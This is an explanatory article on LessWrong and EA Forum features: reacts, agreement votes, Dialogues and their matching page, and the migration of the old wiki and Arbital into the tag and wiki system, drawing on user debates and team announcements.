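| Reporting a change in the reader | "Changed My Mind", "Question Answered", "I notice I'm confused" |
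| Attitude and tone | "Scout Mindset" (trying to find out what is true), "Soldier Mindset" (fighting for a side), "Too Combative?" |
| Quality of the writing | "Clearly Written", "Difficult to Parse", "Smells like LLM" |
| Asking for something or leaving | "Examples?", "Let's make a bet!", "Bowing Out" |
| Feelings and jokes | "Thanks", "Haha!", "Paperclip" (after a thought experiment about an AI that fills the universe with paperclips) |

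It is hard to learn so many icons. During the trial, one user said they were likely to use the elephant, which stood for further questions, as a general sign of approval. People also use the precise reacts to express plain disagreement. "I checked, it's false" was supposed to mean that the reader had looked something up, but one user guessed that it meant only "disagree" in at least a third of cases.

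The team has removed several reacts for similar reasons. "I'd bet this is false" almost never led to a bet, and people used "Locally invalid", which marks a faulty step in reasoning, on arguments they merely disagreed with. When people don't use a react for its stated meaning, it tells readers no more than a vote does.

The EA Forum introduced a much smaller set in 2023, with reacts such as "helpful", "insightful" and "changed my mind". *Forum update: 10 new features, Oct 2023* reported that these had become more popular on comments and said they would now work on posts too. Most reacts showed who had left them, but agreement and disagreement stayed anonymous. One user argued in *Feedback requested EA Forum reactions* that this anonymity was critical, because some people fear that what they say in good faith on the forum could hurt them professionally. If they had to agree or disagree under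 their own names, the totals would be less accurate.

### Seeing the verdict first

Agreement scores and inline reacts show readers other people's opinions before they have formed their own. *LessWrong shows you social signals before the comment* makes this its main complaint and argues that an icon beside a line distracts readers from the text. Its author suspects that such icons have led readers to agree too much with the author's own comments, and sometimes sends readers to a personal website instead.

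The post cites a 2013 randomised experiment by Muchnik and colleagues as evidence that an early upvote influences later voters. It also describes a smaller test on LessWrong, in which the writer Gwern randomly upvoted or downvoted posts by eight authors and added a comment with a stock justification. A month later, the upvoted and downvoted posts differed by about 10 karma on average, which was not statistically significant in so small a sample. Neither experiment tested agreement scores or reacts.

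The post's main proposal was to move the scores below the comment. A defender of the current layout replied that people read only a minority of what they scroll past, perhaps 10% in the defender's own case, and need some sign of quality before they start. This is a good reason to put karma at the top, but not agreement, which isn't meant to measure quality. The defender wanted to keep the two together because seeing them side by side teaches newcomers that LessWrong separates approval from agreement. The critic moved towards a compromise that put karma alone at the top and the voting buttons and agreement score at the bottom. The defender had considered a similar layout but never got it to work well. The front-page feed already puts both scores at the bottom, which is practical there because the feed shortens long comments.

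### Do icons replace replies or silence?

Critics of agreement votes and reacts fear that clicking, which takes less thought than writing, will replace written argument. One LessWrong user said that before the agreement button existed, disagreeing with something pushed them to write a comment, which made them work out exactly what was wrong. They suspected that clicking "disagree" would satisfy the urge to respond. On the EA Forum, Lauren Maria objected in *Lauren Maria's Shortform* that people could now disagree without giving any reason.

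Reacts add to this worry because some of them end conversations. In the discussion under *Reacts now enabled on 100% of posts*, a user compared answering a long, careful comment with the "I already addressed this" react to texting "ok" in reply to a detailed message. The user thought that anyone who had made that much effort should be presumed to be acting in good faith, and had probably misunderstood the point or missed its relevance.

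The team answered that without these reacts, people would often not reply at all. Some users had asked for "Not planning to respond" because they disliked it when people left a discussion without a word. "I already addressed this" was for authors who had put a lot of work into a post and then received objections from people who hadn't read it properly. One defender saw nothing rude in it if two people exchanged several page-long replies and then one of them clicked "not going to respond". Most replies in face-to-face conversation, by contrast, take no more than a few minutes.

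Each account is probably true of some reacts. Few people would write a comment just to say "I saw this" or "Thanks", so people mostly use those icons when they would otherwise have written nothing. "Weak Argument" is more likely to replace a sentence or two of explanation. Reacts meant to prompt more writing don't necessarily work, either. When a team member removed "Elaborate", users protested that no other react served the same purpose, but the team member could not recall it ever leading anyone to elaborate.

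During the rollout, one user proposed turning reacts on for a random half of new posts and comparing how much people wrote in the two groups. Reacts were briefly on by default for half of new posts. The team then extended them to every new post, partly to get data faster and partly because it thought there were too few posts and comments for a useful comparison.

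## What do Dialogues and the wiki add to posts and comments?

Dialogues and the wiki give people ways to write besides posts and comments, unlike votes and reacts, which respond to what someone else has written. A Dialogue lets a few people work through a question in public without any of them writing an essay, and a wiki page gathers what people have worked out about a topic across many posts.

### From Discord chats to "Debates"

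In late 2021 Yudkowsky held a long series of text conversations about the dangers of AI with researchers who included Paul Christiano, Richard Ngo and Ajeya Cotra. *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* collects the logs, which are informal and largely unedited. The participants mostly wrote on Discord, a chat service, and moving the logs into the LessWrong editor afterwards was laborious. The LessWrong team thought the conversations had explored people's disagreements well, and that it could easily build something better for hosting them.

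*[New LW Feature] “Debates”* (Ruby, 2023) announced the first attempt at a dialogue feature. People could hold a debate in private, edit it and publish it later, or hold it live while readers commented on individual replies. The front page would show how many replies were new since the reader's last visit. The team planned to arrange a few debates itself before possibly opening the format to everyone.

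A debate needs two participants who really disagree, and someone still has to find them. The first debate began on 1 April 2023 between two chatbots, GPT-4 and Claude+, on "AI safety via debate", a proposal to have AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Ruby told Claude+ to defend the proposal and GPT-4 to criticise it, but Claude+ agreed with the criticisms within a few turns, which Ruby called "kind of suspicious".

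### How a Dialogue works

In October 2023 the team opened a reworked version, now called Dialogues, to every user. The main reason *Announcing Dialogues* gives is that explaining something to a particular person feels easier than explaining it to anyone who might read a post. Readers would also get the kind of nuance that the post's author normally found only by overhearing people talk in person.

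Suppose Ana wants to question Tom about his view that AI safety research has slowed down.

1. Ana asks Tom whether he is willing, clicks "New Dialogue", enters a title and adds his name. Tom gets a notification, and the Dialogue appears among his drafts.
2. Ana and Tom write at the same time, and each can see the other's words as they type. Tom may start answering before Ana has finished, but he should let her submit her reply first.
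3. Both can still edit what they have submitted. If Ana changes or cuts something Tom wrote, the editor turns her change into a suggestion, which he can accept or reject.
4. After three or four substantial exchanges, they can publish the Dialogue and then carry on. Readers can subscribe to new replies, and each reply puts the Dialogue back in a list on the front page.

The announcement compared the second step to a conversation in which people interrupt each other. Tom can respond as soon as he gets the gist, while Ana still has time to finish her point. Habryka had his best experiences when both people were online together, because they could respond to each other's doubts and confusions as they came up. He recommended publishing early so that the text didn't become enormous and the participants could see whether anyone liked it before putting in more time.

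Early examples include *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, with Kwa and five other people, and an interview with the AI safety researcher Joseph Bloom about choosing that field over biology. The announcement listed five published Dialogues in all, and at least one team member took part in each, so they provide little evidence of whether other users wanted the format.

Users disagreed about whether Dialogues take less effort. One thought a Dialogue took much more work than a comment and earned too little karma for that work. Another replied that all their Dialogues had taken substantially less time than almost any of their posts. The first user looked up these Dialogues, saw that they had done better than expected, and mostly conceded, but added that they themselves were slow to work out what someone believed from that person's writing. Dialogues probably save the most effort for people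 who already find conversation easy.

Others disliked having everything in a single thread. If one person makes four points, the other has to answer all four at length or drop some. Several users wanted Dialogues to allow branches, as ordinary comments do. One of them thought that without branches, a Dialogue was much like chatting on Discord and publishing the log.

### Dialogue Matching

The team first helped people find partners through a comment thread and a private form, then built a matching page, which it announced in *New LessWrong feature*. A retreat organiser had once told the developer who led the work that the most valuable part of an event is usually the hallway conversations between talks. Good organisers also work out who should meet whom, and the developer wanted to see whether software could do this for many people at once. The developer suspected that some important conversations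 weren't happening, and that the site's records of votes and comments could help find them.

The page listed the people a user had upvoted most over the previous 18 months. For each person, it showed how often the user had agreed or disagreed with them, the topics they commented on, and which of their posts the user had read recently. The user ticked anyone they might like to talk to, and that person could see the tick only if they had ticked the user too. When two people matched, they filled in a short form about topics and format, and the software opened a Dialogue with a summary of their answers. Most of the suggested topics came from a poll in which users had stated their views and voted for the disagreements they wanted to see debated.

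People worried about privacy. The team was considering showing users the names of some recently active people who had already ticked them, provided that seeing a name multiplied the odds that the person had ticked them by no more than about five. A 1% chance would then rise to at most about 5%. The team hadn't built this, but a user who seldom voted found that the existing page already seemed to reveal more. They received a notification that somebody new was interested, and the page marked only one person on their short list as recently active. The team replied that it sent these notifications only once a week and that the interested person might not be on the list of people the user had upvoted.

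One critic wanted the site to use only public data, or private data that people had agreed to share, because a team that judges each case separately will eventually make a mistake. A defender replied that developers have no better method than case-by-case judgment for choosing software libraries, which can also have security holes. The critic answered that a site can't run without libraries but can run without revealing private data. This seems right, though little was at stake here, since the worst outcome was that somebody learned who wanted to talk to them.

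The secrecy also had a drawback. One user said that they hesitated to message people only for fear of annoying them, and that an anonymous notification was more annoying than a message. Two others would have talked to almost anyone who had a topic in mind, but had none of their own and so didn't want to tick anybody. They suggested adding a middle level of interest, so that two people would match if one was enthusiastic and the other at least willing.

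### How many people used them?

The team had run only about ten Dialogues before the launch. In the 2023 community survey, 389 people marked which site features they knew how to use. Only about 20% of them knew how to make a Dialogue, although the button was directly below "New Post". This is partly because more than 40% of the survey's respondents had never posted or commented on LessWrong.

Late that year, a team member asked for general feedback in *How do you feel about LessWrong these days*. A few users called Dialogues a great feature or said they liked them. One found some interesting but most "meh", and another was confused about what they were. A third thought that they were generally poor to read, and that the good ones were more like interviews, where someone with something to say finds it easier to tell a curious listener than to write a post. This view supports the team's reason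 for building the format, but interviews are a narrower use than the debates that inspired it.

The same thread shows how hard the team was promoting Dialogues. One user, who had already turned off the notifications, still had to scroll past suggested partners to reach recent comments. The user dismissed each suggestion, but two more appeared when the page reloaded.

The EA Forum adopted Dialogues on 21 November 2023 for a week of debates about where to donate, and warned that it might remove them if few people used them. On LessWrong, a user reported in March 2024 that people now had to start a Dialogue from the other person's profile, and a later comment pointed to a separate Dialogues page. Both are harder to find by chance than the original button, which suggests the format had become a lower priority. The LessWrong team doesn't seem to have published yearly counts of Dialogues, and it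 is unclear whether it still offers Dialogues or matching in 2026.

### Tags and the old wiki

The wiki is for explanations that people can keep improving, while Dialogues and posts belong to the time when they were written. LessWrong has had a wiki since its early days, and in April 2009 Yudkowsky proposed using it for concepts. It ran as a separate site on MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia. LessWrong's *Wiki/Tagging* page lists the posts about its replacement. The team introduced more tags as an experiment in April 2020 and let users create their own that July.

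Starting in September 2020, the team moved 573 pages (about 266,000 words) from the old wiki into the tag system. Ruby described three routes for the move in *Pages Imported from the Old Wiki*.

| Route | Pages | Result | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tag | 76 | Users can apply the page to posts | "Planning Fallacy", "Free Will" |
| Merged | 111 | The old page joins an existing tag for the same concept | "Confirmation Bias", "Dark Arts" |
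| Wiki-only | 386 | The article survives, but users can't apply it to posts | "Overconfidence", "Chat Logs" |

Two-thirds of the pages became wiki-only. Some covered minor ideas or weren't about concepts at all, and others overlapped heavily with an existing page. Ruby preferred one tag for each cluster of ideas, with links to the related articles, so that a post wouldn't collect three to five nearly identical tags. Moderators can change a page's status with a checkbox.

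A tag page has an explanation at the top and a list of posts below it. Users vote on how relevant the tag is to each post, and by default the most relevant posts come first. A newcomer can read a short definition and then the most relevant posts, which may not be the most popular ones. *Our plans for hosting an EA wiki on the Forum* acknowledges that treating articles as tags could feel weird, but lists as a benefit that many articles would have a growing list of relevant posts attached.

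### What happened to one merged page

"Dark Arts" is LessWrong's slang for persuasion that relies on deception or manipulation. The old wiki defined them as rhetorical techniques that exploit cognitive biases, and also discussed PowerPoint, advertising and a future of mind control. The new site already had a tag with the same name.

At first, the software joined the revision histories of the old wiki page and the tag but kept the tag's text as the current version. On LessWrong's *Dark Arts* page, the first revision after the last one from the old wiki therefore adds 411 characters and removes 3,053. A user noticed that the passage on persuasive technology was missing and suggested keeping such detail on separate wiki-only pages. A team member replied that tag pages should be full wiki pages, however long, and that nobody had yet combined the two texts by hand.

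Editors then worked on the definition, which one of them had marked with "FIXME: This definition is wrong". A later revision restored about 2,900 characters of the old text, and the next removed the first sentence's claim that reasons unrelated to truth are "bad".

The merged *Dark Arts* page reads a bit like two articles. It starts with a concise definition and an example from a post about using irrational techniques to be more productive. The next four paragraphs come from the old wiki, and in them a management professor compares PowerPoint to a disease. Ruby had chosen to keep too much rather than too little, and expected some pages to seem strange.

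The list of posts works better. The first entry, "Dark Arts of Rationality", has 264 karma, while the post with the most karma, at 298, is near the bottom because it is only loosely about manipulation. The list also includes posts from 2025, although nobody has edited the text since November 2021. Tagging a new post takes a few seconds, but the explanation improves only when somebody reads the post and rewrites the article.

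### The Arbital import

Arbital was meant to be a successor to Wikipedia. The project ended in 2017, but it left behind a large body of writing on mathematics and AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Yudkowsky alone had written about a quarter of a million words there, nearly as much as the entire old LessWrong wiki. By early 2025 the site loaded slowly or not at all, and nobody could log in. The LessWrong team worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to move the public pages and many of Arbital's features to LessWrong, and announced the move that February in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*.

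The biggest change was "lenses", which are tabs containing different versions of a page. Habryka said they address what he considers the central problem of any wiki, which is deciding which edits to accept. When he reads a Wikipedia article on a subject he knows well, he often thinks he could write a much better one, but whoever wrote the existing article would probably try to get his version reverted. On LessWrong he can add his version as a lens and leave the original alone. LessWrong orders lenses by how many people like them, so a better version can eventually take the original's place. Several users found the name confusing and preferred "version" or "perspective".

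Readers can now "like" a page or a lens under their own name. A like has the weight of the reader's strong vote but doesn't change anyone's karma. Likes affect the order of pages on the Concepts page, the wiki's main index, where each page is ranked by its own score or that of its most popular lens, whichever is higher. If a page has 30 points and one of its lenses has 50, the page appears above one ranked at 40.

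One user objected that this buries useful tags whose articles nobody has liked. "Rationality Quotes" had 136 tagged posts but a score of zero. The user suggested ranking pages by something like $(k+10)(t+10)$, where $k$ is the score and $t$ the number of tagged posts. "Rationality Quotes" would then get 10 × 146 = 1,460, while a page with a score of 50 and ten tagged posts would get 60 × 20 = 1,200. Someone replied that people should decide what deserves attention, and that anyone who valued the page could like it. But by their own account, much of the existing score came from them and Ben Pace, who had gone through the pages together, so the order at first mostly reflected two people's judgement.

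The import also added inline reacts to wiki text and brought back "claims", statements within a page that readers can mark with how likely they think each is to be true. LessWrong had offered nearly the same feature through software from Ought, a nonprofit research lab, but made the old predictions read-only when Ought closed the service. Users could also now create wiki-only pages, most of which had previously come from the old wiki.

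It is still easier to argue with a post than with one of these articles. When a reader who wanted to dispute an Arbital page about the goals of AI systems clicked the comment button, the article disappeared and a prompt asked for proposed changes to it. A team member agreed that the wording overemphasized changes, but thought comments should be less prominent on wiki pages because they go out of date.

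### Who gets credit for wiki work?

Editing the wiki brings much less recognition than writing a good post, which brings karma, replies and a page with the writer's name at the top. In *Proposal*, Gwern argued that writing an anonymous account of what everyone agrees on is "not too rewarding", and that very few people seriously edit even Wikipedia. Some LessWrong users don't think of the wiki as something to write for. In the 2023 discussion *What wiki-editing features would make you use the LessWrong wiki more*, one user saw it as a system of tags for finding related posts.

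The team had already tried to fix this in June 2021, when it announced an update on attribution and karma for wiki work. Users could vote on individual revisions to reward good ones, but according to the Arbital announcement, this "didn't quite work out". Voting on revisions also wouldn't have shown readers which pages were good, which is the purpose of the new likes. But because likes don't affect karma, a hurried comment can now earn its author more karma than a wiki page that dozens of people like.

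Before the Arbital import, Gwern proposed giving each topic a shared entry that anyone could edit and, below it, signed entries that only their authors could edit. A signed entry could be a full essay, a list of links, or two sentences objecting to the shared version. It would work as a comment, so readers could reply to it. People would link to their own entries when they commented elsewhere, and over time these links would become an index to their thinking. Other editors could later copy the best material into the shared entry.

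Habryka's main doubt was about how to divide the subject matter. He thought shared wikis did well on subjects with obvious structure, such as video games, where the programmers have already separated the levels from the enemies. A personal wiki is interesting partly because its author divides the world differently from others, so users would need an easy way to write about concepts without a shared entry. Gwern answered that the proposal already allowed this. A researcher could write a signed entry on their own idea, and others could turn it into a shared page if the idea caught on.

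Lenses implement part of this plan by letting people write their own version without overwriting somebody else's. But each lens is an alternative to the whole article, on a separate tab. Gwern wanted signed entries to appear on the same page as the shared one, and to be so easy to start that a person might add one sentence and gradually be drawn into writing more. The difference matters because Gwern knew of no wiki with competing versions that had really succeeded. Such wikis usually have so few editors that the alternative versions stay empty or their authors abandon them, and Gwern named Arbital as an example. Lenses help people who already want to rewrite an article, but they do less to attract new editors.

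They also leave much of the problem of credit unsolved. After the import, a user asked for a list of the articles a given person had worked on. Profile pages listed only individual edits, so if someone had changed one article many times, its title filled their page. A team member agreed that such a list was an obvious thing to want, but said the site didn't have it yet.
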